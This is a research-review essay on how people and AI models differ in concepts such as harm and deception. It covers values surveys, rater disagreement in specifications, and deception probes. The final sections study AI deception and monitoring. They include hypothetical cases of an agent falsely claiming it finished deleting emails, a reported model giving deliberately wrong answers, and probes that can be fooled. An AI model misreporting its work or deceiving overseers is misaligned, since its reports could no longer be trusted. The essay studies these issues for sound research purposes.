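*Carefully Considering Culture* uses consensus analysis, which infers a group's shared answers from its members' agreement alone, to compare ten models with people in ten countries. The researchers took 146 questions in 12 domains from the World Values Survey. Five of the countries, including Japan and Germany, have little ethnic diversity, and the other five, including Peru and the United States, have more.

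For each country, the ten models answered six wordings of every question, which gave 60 sets of answers. Most wordings asked how someone from that country would answer. The researchers inferred one answer key from the models and another from the people, rounded the answers in both keys to whole numbers and counted how often the keys matched. They also compared how much of the variation the first factor explained in each group, which is higher when respondents agree more. A positive number in the last column below means the models agreed with one another more than the people did.

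| Domain | Countries | Answers matched | Models' agreement minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Less diverse | 88% | +0.12 |
| | More diverse | 80% | +0.23 |
| Happiness and well-being | Less diverse | 36% | −0.31 |
| | More diverse | 44% | −0.03 |
| Ethical values | Less diverse | 50% | −0.22 |
| | More diverse | 34% | −0.10 |

Models' answers agreed with one another more than people's did in 10 of the 12 domains for the more diverse countries, and in 8 of 12 for the others. The researchers interpret this as models exaggerating how much people agree. But the models were asked how someone from Peru, for example, would answer, which encourages a guess about the typical Peruvian. Sixty well-informed people asked to guess would also agree with one another more than 60 Peruvians answering for themselves.

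The 60 sets of answers are also not a sample of a population. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so differences within a model come almost entirely from the wording of the question. Half of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen family and may share mistakes, whereas consensus analysis assumes that respondents err independently. The calculation also ignores the sign of a respondent's competence, so a model that consistently answered the opposite of the key could appear competent.

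The percentages for corruption and happiness each come from five questions in five countries, so 88% is 22 matches out of 25 and 36% is 9. The corruption questions used a four-point scale, where averages often round to 2 or 3, so even a poor guess has a good chance of matching. Exact matches are harder on ten-point scales, such as those for attitudes to science, where models matched 36% and 48%.

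The survey also mostly measures people's experiences and values rather than their concepts. The questions labelled "happiness" cover how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter, or felt unsafe at home. A Dutch person who has never been hungry and a Peruvian who often has can give opposite answers even if they share the same concept of hunger.

One set of questions asks how essential free elections, equal rights for women, obedience to rulers and other things are to democracy. These questions come closer to testing a concept, because the answers are a fair measure of a person's intension of "democracy". But the study reports a score only for political culture as a whole, where models matched 49% of answers in the less diverse countries and 24% in the others. A separate analysis of the democracy questions would be more useful for comparing concepts.

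### Is a national dish like a currency?

A model might give one answer by default and still represent how people differ. The position paper *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) argues that representing this variation matters more than knowledge of particular cultures, because a system often has no information about a user's background and must allow for the possibility that it could be unfamiliar. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* (ICML 2026) tests eight models for knowledge of this variation across 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion and currency.

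*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes the method. The researchers asked a model the same question about every country, recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer, and calculated how similar the probabilities were between countries. They summarised the table of similarities with two numbers. The effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns of answers. It ranges from 1, if all countries have the same answers, to 170, if no two have anything in common. The spectral gap ratio is high when the answers are broadly similar across countries and low when they aren't.

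Currency should have a high effective rank and a low ratio, because most countries have their own. Religion should be low on both, because a few religions group countries into blocs. The researchers expected food to be high on both, because cuisines vary but neighbouring countries share ingredients and dishes. According to MBZUAI, food instead had a high effective rank and a low ratio in all eight models, like currency, as if each country's cooking were unique to it. They conclude that models have learned national food as a set of stereotyped labels.

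The measure could produce this result. If a model answers "pho" for Vietnam and "pad thai" for Thailand, the two answers do not overlap, even if the model represents both as rice noodles. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, and they also put national dishes near currency at the country-specific end, with convenience foods near the other end. But the ranking doesn't show whether people group cuisines by region. MBZUAI also reports that GPT-2 treated countries as alike in every domain, so if GPT-2 was one of the eight, its error was different.

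Larger models were not consistently better. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did better than one with 70 billion. But size does help with some cultural tasks. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), scores for culturally appropriate answers in Arabic rose from 1.98 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 3.77 for one with 27 billion parameters. Knowing what is appropriate in one culture may be a different skill from knowing how 170 countries resemble one another.

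To see whether the second skill is useful, the ICML researchers ran 1,200 conversations in which six models recommended recipes to simulated users whose breakfast habits came from ten real volunteers. The Llama models, which had scored well on structure, asked better questions and suggested more fitting recipes. The Gemma models did worse, although they had scored well on tests of cultural facts. With so few models, some other difference between the two families could explain this. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample of the conversations and ranked them much as the automated judge had, but they found the recipes repetitive and clichéd.

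### Where models stand on the map of values

Social scientists often summarise the World Values Survey with a map that has two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compares OpenAI's models with countries on such a map. GPT-4o's answers were on average 2.42 units from a country's position. Naming the country in the prompt reduced this distance by about a third, to 1.57.

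*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reviews such studies and reports that models' answers most often resemble those of the United States or other Western countries. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that five open models all fall in one small region of the map when the prompt states no nationality. The researchers used a program to search for instructions that work better than naming the country, and the gains varied by model.

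Language models do not always default to Western views. *Calibrated to Whom?* cites a study in which GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. When Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models open questions about culture, the answers tended towards countries such as Japan. The developer's country may also matter. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a four-page workshop paper, reports that Western models put more weight on autonomy and Chinese models on harmony.

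Part of the disagreement may come from how the questions are asked, since a model can answer differently when it must choose from a list than when it can answer freely. A model could also favor Japanese examples and still give American answers on a values survey. So "Western" is at best a rough description of models' defaults.

Customs also vary within a country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) surveyed everyday customs in five regions of India and reported that models default to Central and North Indian practices when the question doesn't mention a region. A user in Kerala could therefore get an answer that is right for another part of India but wrong for Kerala.

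The defaults may arise late in training. Cohere (2026), a Canadian AI company, used one of its models to label signs of culture in training prompts. It found that these signs become scarcer in the data for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If the defaults do arise late, a model could have learned about many cultures earlier and still draw on a narrow range of them in its answers.

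Some evidence suggests that models retain such knowledge. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared distances between countries in models' internal representations with distances in the survey. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlations were 0.34, 0.28 and 0.52 for three models. Geographic distance alone correlated with the survey at 0.25, but the link between models and survey remained when the researchers compared countries equally far apart and in the same part of the world. So the models represent some differences in values between countries, whether or not their default answers reflect them.

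Safety ratings show where people draw the boundary of a concept like harm more directly than values surveys do, because raters have to decide whether particular content is acceptable. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found that raters' cultural zone helped explain their ratings in six datasets, beyond the usual demographic factors. They estimate that about 10% of items are culturally sensitive, meaning that a panel without enough cultural variety is likely to misclassify them as safe. Models could not reliably replace the raters, but they helped identify items that people from several cultures should check, which requires only a rough idea of where people differ.

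### Asking in another language

Changing the language of a question sometimes makes models' answers less like those of that language's speakers. If models had learned a separate set of concepts with each language, the change might make their answers more like those of its speakers. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked medical professionals and 11 open models whether chatbots should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it. Among the professionals, 57% of Americans preferred adapting it, compared with 35% of Germans. Yet English prompts pushed the models towards giving the same answer, and German prompts towards adapting it.

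*Clash of Languages* (2026) finds that the position models treat as neutral shifts with the language, based on 14 political topics in 16 languages. The researchers grouped languages with similar neutral positions and compared the groups with Samuel Huntington's civilisations, such as Western, Islamic and Hindu. Over 330 versions of the analysis, the match was hardly better than chance (median adjusted Rand index 0.03). Huntington's scheme is crude, so other cultural differences may still play a part, but accidents of the training text in each language could also explain the shifts.

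Some recent models hardly change their answers when the language changes. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how eight models would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. Mistral answered yes to 17% of the questions in German and to 82% of those it answered in Romansh, but it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting those refusals as no would lower the Romansh figure to about 48%.

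The language of a prompt can even override information the model has about the user. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) defines an inconsistency as a case where the same user asks the same question in two languages and gets answers with different meanings. For example, a model may answer a question in Spanish by describing customs in Spain, even though the user's profile lists a different country of origin.

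A model should give the same answer to a ballot question in every language, because the proposal is the same. For questions about what a word covers, the right answer may differ between languages. English and Mopan Maya speakers, for example, may disagree about whether an honest mistake is a lie. If they do, a model that gave the same verdict in both languages would be wrong in one of them, and a test that rewards consistency would penalise a model for answering correctly in both.

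### The newest models

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. Murthy and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters, and the ICML researchers tested none above 70 billion. The Swiss results suggest that inconsistency between languages in weak models is a poor predictor of inconsistency in stronger ones.

Differences from surveyed people may be more persistent. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), models played citizens with assigned backgrounds and answered survey questions. GPT-6-sol's answers were on average 31 points from the real survey results, about the same as those of the much older GPT-4.1-mini, at 30. DeepSeek-V4.1 was closest, at 23. Shuffling the options or forcing a choice barely changed GPT-6-sol's results. However, the questions were about public priorities, and people with identical concepts can have different priorities.

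*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and one model each from Google and Alibaba on ten survey questions for 40 countries. It finds that the models are better at placing a country on the values map than at tracking how it has moved. A model that is out of date about a society's values may be out of date about its concepts too, especially where the meaning of a word such as "harm" has widened, but nobody seems to have tested this.

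There also seem to be no published tests of conceptual diversity in the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Marti and colleagues' questions would make such a test easy to run. A researcher could ask a model whether a seal is more like a penguin or a whale, and then what percentage of Americans would choose the penguin. In the original experiment, 55% of participants did. A model that always chose the whale but estimated the percentage correctly would have only one variant of the concept "seal", along with an accurate estimate of how many people answer differently.

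## How can values be specified when people understand the words differently?

A model that represents people's different concepts of harm still needs instructions about which one to act on. Developers write these instructions in a specification, a document describing how a model should behave, which some call a constitution. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024, and its *Model Release Notes* list an update on 18 August 2026. Before a word like "harmful" in such a document can affect a model, authors choose it, raters apply it, and a training program combines their ratings. Differences between people's concepts can disappear at each step.

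### From the word to the model

When several people writing a specification agree that a model should avoid harmful answers, each may mean something different by "harmful". The finished document contains only the word, so readers can't tell whether the writers agreed on anything more. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a specification should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", and reports that contributors can often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. It adds that this work will remain necessary as models become more capable, because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make.

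Raters, who may be people or other models, then compare pairs of answers and choose the better or safer one. Where the written principles conflict or don't cover a case, raters have to use their own judgment. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that nobody can recover those judgments from the final labels alone. Suppose that 60% of potential raters would call an answer harmless and 40% would call it harmful. A company that asks three of them and keeps the majority verdict will record "harmful" 35% of the time. Over many similar answers, its labels will seem full of random errors, even if every rater is perfectly consistent.

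Training then combines the labels. In the usual method, which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe, a program called a reward model learns to give each answer a score *r*. The difference between two scores predicts how often raters prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If six out of ten raters prefer A, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Ten undecided raters who each chose A with probability 0.6 would, on average, produce the same difference. The reward model therefore can't distinguish a group with two firm concepts from a group with one vague concept.

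Next, the language model learns to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, this multiplies its odds of giving A rather than B by

$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

where a smaller β lets the model move further. If A and B were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the model will end up giving A about 98% of the time. A majority of six to four among the raters has become near-unanimity in the model's behaviour.

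### How differently do readers apply the same rules?

Buyl and colleagues tested how closely raters' choices follow written principles. They used two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, in which people had chosen which of two chatbot answers they preferred. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as avoiding racism and being helpful. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, people had still chosen the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in Peking University's.

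The researchers call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The principles came from a different project, so the raters were not trying to follow them, and GPT-4o gives only one possible reading of a principle. Reward models trained on Anthropic's dataset went against the principles in 22 to 23% of these cases, less often than the raters had. Training seems to have removed some of the variation, though we can't tell from the figures how much of what was removed was error and how much reflected a minority's concept.

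Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested more directly whether models read a specification the same way. They gave three models OpenAI's full Model Spec and asked whether each of 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of models agreed on 68 to 77% of the answers, compared with the 51 to 54% expected if they had flagged answers at random at the same rates.

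In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response provided one. o3 rated the response compliant because the curriculum contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the factual accuracy requirement. People who disagree about whether Nora can be dishonest without saying anything false might disagree about the curriculum in the same way.

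Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations rather than oversights. They designed their requests to force a choice between two values, so judges would probably agree more about ordinary requests. The judges are also 2025 models, and OpenAI has since revised the specification. But models also disagree without such difficult requests. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20% of samples from BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers. It argues that human raters would probably disagree more, since earlier research found more disagreement among people than among models on safety tasks.

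### A mistake or a different concept?

Raters who split six to four on whether an answer is harmful may be guessing, or they may have two different concepts of harm. Collecting more ratings of the same answer will not reveal a shared verdict in either case, and if they have two concepts, it will only measure the split more precisely. Asking the same people again later helps to tell which explanation is right, as with Ben and Carla. If each of ten raters says "harmful" at random 40% of the time, the chance that exactly the same four will say it again is about 1 in 840.

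Raters can disagree without making a mistake or having different concepts. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, sorted disagreements by their source. Some were errors, some were cases where both answers were correct, and some followed from another disagreement. For example, a rater who thinks a comment is harmless won't name anyone it harms. Counting that as a second disagreement would exaggerate how much the raters differ. Only the remaining disagreements could reflect deeper differences. The paper reports that the categories were often hard to apply.

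*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes measuring how ambiguous a set of rules is, for a given case, by the spread of verdicts among reasonable interpreters. The measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

where *p*(*y*) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict *y*. Unanimity gives 0 bits, a split of nine to one gives 0.47, and a split of six to four gives 0.97. Authors could use this to find the cases that most need clearer rules. But ten careless raters can also produce a score of 0.97, so it is worth checking for mistakes first. Someone also has to decide who counts as reasonable, and could exclude a minority merely because its concept is unfamiliar.

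### Ten raters and a bakery

Suppose the owner of a bakery chain asks a chatbot for a plan to win customers from a family bakery by lawfully charging less, even if the family has to close. The chatbot provides a plan, and ten people rate whether its answer is harmful. Six say it isn't, because they think that harming people means wronging them and that fair competition wrongs nobody. The other four say it is, because they count any serious loss as harm. All ten understand the plan and give the same ratings a week later.

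A developer could respond in at least five ways:

| Response | What it assumes about sharing | Result for the bakery plan |
|---|---|---|
| One answer key, with raters weighted by agreement | Everyone has the same concept, but some apply it better | Not harmful, with odds of more than 100,000 to 1 |
| A key for each group | People share a concept within each group | Not harmful on one key, harmful on the other |
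| Training on the distribution of answers | People need not share a concept, but the raters represent the public | A 40% chance that a person would call it harmful |
| A stipulated definition with worked cases | People can apply a stated concept that is not their own | Not harmful, if the definition exempts fair competition |
| Asking the user | The user's concept is the one that matters for the task | A question about what the owner wants to avoid |

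### One key or several?

Weighting raters by agreement works best when some of them are careless. Suppose the ten raters judge 100 answers and two of them click at random. Those two will often differ from the others even on easy answers, so a cultural consensus model will give their votes almost no weight.

Suppose instead that no rater is careless. All ten agree on 80 of the answers, and on the other 20, including the bakery plan, they split into the same two groups, of six and four, each time. Like the cooks and botanists who disagreed about tomatoes, they pass the usual test for a single answer key. The minority look slightly less competent, with estimates of about 0.80 against 0.95 for the majority. Combining the votes gives the very high odds in the table. If a company then rehired only the raters with the highest estimates, it would lose everyone who thought the plan harmful.

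Using experts does not necessarily solve the problem. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examines experts' ratings of AI safety in mental health and attributes their disagreements to different frameworks and norms, not to demographic background. If experts competently apply different frameworks, a model that gives more weight to the most typical of them will not bring them into agreement.

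Separate keys would preserve both concepts of harm, and they work well when the setting determines which group's key to use. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of nurses, who may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and physicians, who may focus on diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their answers could hide this difference, but a tool built for nurses could follow the nurses' key.

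Often, though, it is unclear whose ratings to use. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings of online content from members of the targeted group and from outsiders. The differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.01), but their direction varied. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than group members did, and content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Deferring to the targeted group would therefore make a filter stricter on content about some groups and more lenient on content about others. Always using the stricter ratings would overrule many Black raters about content that targets Black people.

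It may also be hard to tell who belongs to which group. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* analyzed a September 2021 survey of 2,105 American adults using a consensus model that allows several answer keys. The 62 questions covered AI's risks and benefits, its regulation and how responsible various uses were. The model found four keys, shared by groups of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. On a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), the groups' ratings of automating manufacturing jobs were 0.18, 0.75, 0.02 and 0.94. An average weighted by group size would be 0.36, which is not close to any group's rating.

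The keys may partly reflect general enthusiasm or a habit of choosing the ends of a scale, so they may not be four concepts of responsible AI. One of the smaller groups was consistently the most positive and another the most negative. The survey also predates ChatGPT. Age, gender and location did little to predict which key a person used, so a developer could not use them to choose a key for a user. Asking each user about a few contested cases would work better. In the bakery example, one question would show which group someone belongs to, but not whether to use the owner's key or the rival's.

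### Keeping the split

Training on the distribution of answers avoids choosing a key in advance. Instead of learning that the plan is harmless, the model learns that 40% of people would call it harmful. This is most useful when a developer has to weigh two kinds of mistake. If *p* is the share of people who would call an answer harmful, one simple rule is to refuse when

$$p \times \text{cost of giving a harmful answer} > (1-p) \times \text{cost of refusing a harmless one}$$

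At 40%, the system should refuse if giving a harmful answer is more than 1.5 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. A minority that fears something serious can therefore affect the result, which would be almost impossible under the weighted key.

However, the percentage does not show which raters disagreed. Suppose four out of ten raters also call a harsh restaurant review harmful. Allowing both answers goes against the judgment of four raters if they are the same four people, and of eight if they are four different people.

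Choosing a verdict at random in proportion to people's answers would be worse. If a model did this separately for five cases that all divided the raters the same way, all five verdicts would match one group's only 9% of the time. It would usually treat fair competition as harmful in some cases and harmless in others, unlike any of the people it had learned from.

The percentage may also include mistakes. *NUTMEG* (2025) notes that many methods of learning from disagreement preserve careless or hostile ratings along with genuine differences. It proposes a model that uses raters' groups to remove errors while keeping systematic differences between groups. This should help when the developer knows the relevant groups. But if background predicts people's concepts as poorly as in the responsible AI survey, a minority spread across all the groups could still look like noise. Even without mistakes,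 ten raters are too few to estimate the public's view precisely. A split of six to four is compatible with about 17% to 69% of the public calling the plan harmful.

### Defining the word

A definition can make raters agree without changing their ordinary concepts. For example, a rule might classify an answer as harmful if it helps someone cause serious loss through force, deception or lawbreaking, and include a worked case in which winning customers with lower prices is not harmful. All ten raters, including the four who think the rule is too narrow, could then apply it to the bakery, much as a judge can apply a law she would have voted against. The public can also see the rule and object to it.

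OpenAI's Model Spec uses this approach. Besides general rules, it contains lists of considerations to weigh and short examples, often of difficult requests near an important boundary. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies it, while the non-compliant answer begins with ethical questions. A model that reasoned by analogy from this example would probably help the bakery owner too.

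But people can disagree about how far an example extends. OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues think the tobacco example implies that the models should have written it. One could reply that the essay, unlike a business plan, would have to mislead its readers about the facts. The example alone doesn't show whether this difference matters.

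The same problem arises with honesty. OpenAI wants its models to be polite without telling white lies that could amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interests. This guidance is clearer than "be honest", and it rules out false praise for a soup recipe that a user hopes to sell. But a reader still has to decide whether false praise for a soup that everyone has already eaten works against anybody's interests.

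*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* suggests two remedies borrowed from law: restricting how interpreters may read the rules, and refining the rules themselves. Both can make verdicts more consistent, but neither ensures that those verdicts fit what the public means by the word. OpenAI reports that compliance with its specification rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This is good evidence that its models increasingly behave as the company intends, but much weaker evidence that they avoid what users would call harm, since a model could comply perfectly with a definition of harm that four out of ten people reject.

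### Asking the user

People often settle differences in how they understand a word by talking. *Alignment Games* describes how an AI and a user might do the same. In its example, the user asks for a poster to be made more appealing to a five-year-old. The user wants bold shapes and little text, but the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. Telling it to make the poster "less childish" might change the wrong thing, because the user can't see how the AI interpreted the request.

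The framework breaks an interpretation into parts that can differ separately, including which attributes matter, what values they should have, how they constrain one another and which take priority. The AI first shows its interpretation, for example that "appealing" means colourful, rounded and full of pictures. The user can then add a missing attribute, give a counterexample or change the priorities. The user and the AI stop when the remaining differences between their concepts no longer matter for the task.

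For the bakery plan, the chatbot could explain that it is treating the rival's closure as acceptable and ask whether the owner agrees. She might answer that she wants more customers but does not want to ruin the family. That exchange would reveal more about her concept of an acceptable plan than strangers' ratings would. Asking works best in cases like the poster, where the user knows what she wants and will be affected by the result.

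The evidence for the framework is still thin. Its main examples reinterpret problems that users had with three existing systems, such as a quiz generator that struggled to identify the important parts of a textbook, but they do not test whether the proposed conversations would have solved those problems. The interpretation on the screen also may not accurately describe what happens inside the model. A chatbot could display the owner's definition of harm and still produce a plan that violates it.

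Developers also need to test when a model asks for clarification. Razeghi points out that datasets of ready-made answers can't show how often a model would do this in real use, or how it would behave later in the conversation. A model might choose a clarifying question whenever a test offers it as an option, but never ask one unprompted.

Even if the chatbot learns exactly what the owner means by harm, it hasn't consulted the family across the street. The owner may not count lost customers as harm, but she profits from that definition. The case for asking the user is therefore weakest where people disagree about harm to someone else.

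A developer can combine these responses. OpenAI already distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they often can. Users' own concepts seem a good guide to matters that mainly affect them, such as whether a story is too frightening. When other people would be harmed, a public definition is fairer than the user's preference, because those people can at least find out which concept the system applies and contest it. Publishing how raters disagreed would also help. The four raters who thought the bakery plan was harmful might still be overruled, but the record would not list their verdicts as errors.

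## What should a monitor for harm or deception be matched to?

Once a developer has defined harm or deception, they need a way to check whether a model's behaviour fits the definition. People can read only a fraction of what a popular model writes, and the text alone may not reveal a lie. Researchers therefore also build monitors that use the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They hope to find a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to deception. To find it, they first need examples of deception, and people disagree about what counts.

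### How a pattern of numbers gets a name

The simplest such monitor is a linear probe. It takes the list of activations *h* at some point in the text, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to best separate the examples somebody labelled deceptive from those labelled honest. Only the labels connect the probe to the human concept, so the same procedure with labels for rudeness would produce a rudeness probe.

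*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes two common ways to label examples for training a probe. Some researchers use simple true and false statements, so the probe learns to tell falsehoods from truths. Others take one set of factual statements and put an instruction to be honest or dishonest in front of each. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use the second method and ignore the end of each statement, so an example might stop at "The blue whale is the". The statement is then the same in the honest and dishonest examples, so the probe can respond only to the effect of the instruction. Both kinds of probe are treated as lie detectors, but the first detects false statements and the second detects something closer to an intention.

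A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, perhaps 16,000, of which only a few are active at a time. *SAGE* (2025) points out that the features come without meanings, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect passages that activate a feature and ask a language model to describe it. The model then uses the description to predict how strongly other passages will activate the feature, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations is the feature's score. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote the descriptions and made the predictions.

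A feature called "deception" is therefore one whose passages a language model associated with deception. The speaker in those passages may be lying, or may be an honest person talking about lies, and a monitor needs to tell the two apart.

### Would someone else choose the same name?

Two methods can describe the same feature quite differently. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), one method described a feature as third-person singular verbs, and another described it as the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to fit the first description did not activate the feature.

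People agree more when they judge a description that already exists. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of descriptions of 40 features on a five-point scale, and 92.5% of their ratings were within one point of each other. They agreed on only 70% of the features when they labeled each one's relation as equivalent, shift or break (Cohen's kappa 0.58). In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated GPT-5-mini's task of predicting which passages would activate each of 30 features. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. A high match rate is easy to get if most passages are clearly unrelated to the feature.

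In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between features, where 1 means all of it. When they switched between two models for describing the features, the most stable of four scoring methods reached 0.75 for features from one language model and 0.85 for features from another. The least stable reached 0.30 and 0.13. When they kept the same describing model but drew a new sample of passages from the same collection, no method exceeded 0.35. A high score for a "deception" feature may therefore depend heavily on which passages were sampled.

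Even a correct label may not identify a single feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed the labels that experts had written for 722 features and found only 235 different ones. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features, and 82.1% of features shared their label with at least one other. On average, someone who knows only the label is as uncertain as if they were choosing among seven features. If several features are labelled "deception", they may track different kinds of deception.

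### Which of these is deception?

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to delete old emails. People could reasonably attach at least five concepts to the word "deception" when they judge what it does:

- False statement: the AI says something untrue.
- Knowing falsehood: the AI says something it believes is untrue.
- Intent to mislead: the AI tries, by any means, to give someone a false belief.
- Misleading statement: the AI says something, true or false, that it expects to give the user a false belief.
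- Misleading omission: the same, but silence counts too.

| Case | False statement | Knowing falsehood | Intent to mislead | Misleading statement | Misleading omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It deletes nothing, and says it has finished so that the user won't check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty tool reports success, and the AI passes this on | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| It thinks it failed and claims success to hide this, but the emails are in fact gone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
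| It stops halfway and says "I deleted 400 emails" so that the user will think it finished | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It says the same because the report form asks only for a number, but expects the user to misunderstand | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It deletes a contract by accident and says nothing, with no aim of hiding it, but expects the user to assume the contract is safe | No | No | No | No | Yes |
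| In a story the user asked for, a character lies about deleting emails | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No |

Any two variants classify at least one case differently. Nora's remark, that she had never tasted a soup like it, belongs in the fourth row.

Models also produce contested cases that rarely arise with people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes asking Google's Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses, with a warning that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong answer looks like a knowing falsehood, but hardly like an attempt to mislead anyone. In another case, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and Gemini was then very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith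 and colleagues think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but not knowingly so.

One target for such a monitor is strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. This is hard to distinguish from habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened.

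### Two perfect probes that disagree

All five variants agree about plain lies and plain honesty, so a probe that scores perfectly on those could be tracking any of them. Suppose a probe's score is

$$s = aF + cI$$

where *F* is 1 if the statement is false, *I* is 1 if the speaker intends to mislead, and each is otherwise 0. A plain lie scores *a* + *c* and an honest truth scores 0, so any positive weights separate them perfectly. Put the threshold halfway between. If *a* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.2, the probe will flag an honest mistake, which scores 0.8, and pass a misleading truth, which scores 0.2. With the weights swapped, it will do the opposite. No number of plain lies and honest truths can show which probe a developer has.

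*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates a similar ambiguity with a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret number, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to recover the secret number from conversations with allies, where it always matches the expected answer. A probe that tracks either one will therefore score perfectly on those conversations, even though the two are always opposite in conversations with rivals.

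Jayabahu measured performance with the AUROC (or AUC), here the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random conversation where the number is 1 than to a random one where it is 0. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and ranking everything backwards gives 0. Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B, trained under different system prompts, were both right about every new ally conversation. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

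Training on both kinds of conversation removed the ambiguity. For a Gemma model that had learned to deceive rivals, the AUROC rose from 0.006 to 1.000. The second set of probes was also trained on about twice as many examples, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from separating truth from the expected answer. The game is very simple, and the probes may have detected only a copy of the number in the prompt. But the ambiguity follows from the labels and would arise in any model.

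The same problem would arise with harm. Requests for poisons and explosives count as harmful under every variant of "harm", so a probe trained on them could score perfectly and we still wouldn't know whether it would flag the bakery owner's plan to undercut a rival.

### Do deception probes work on other kinds of deception?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, evasion and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. A generic probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

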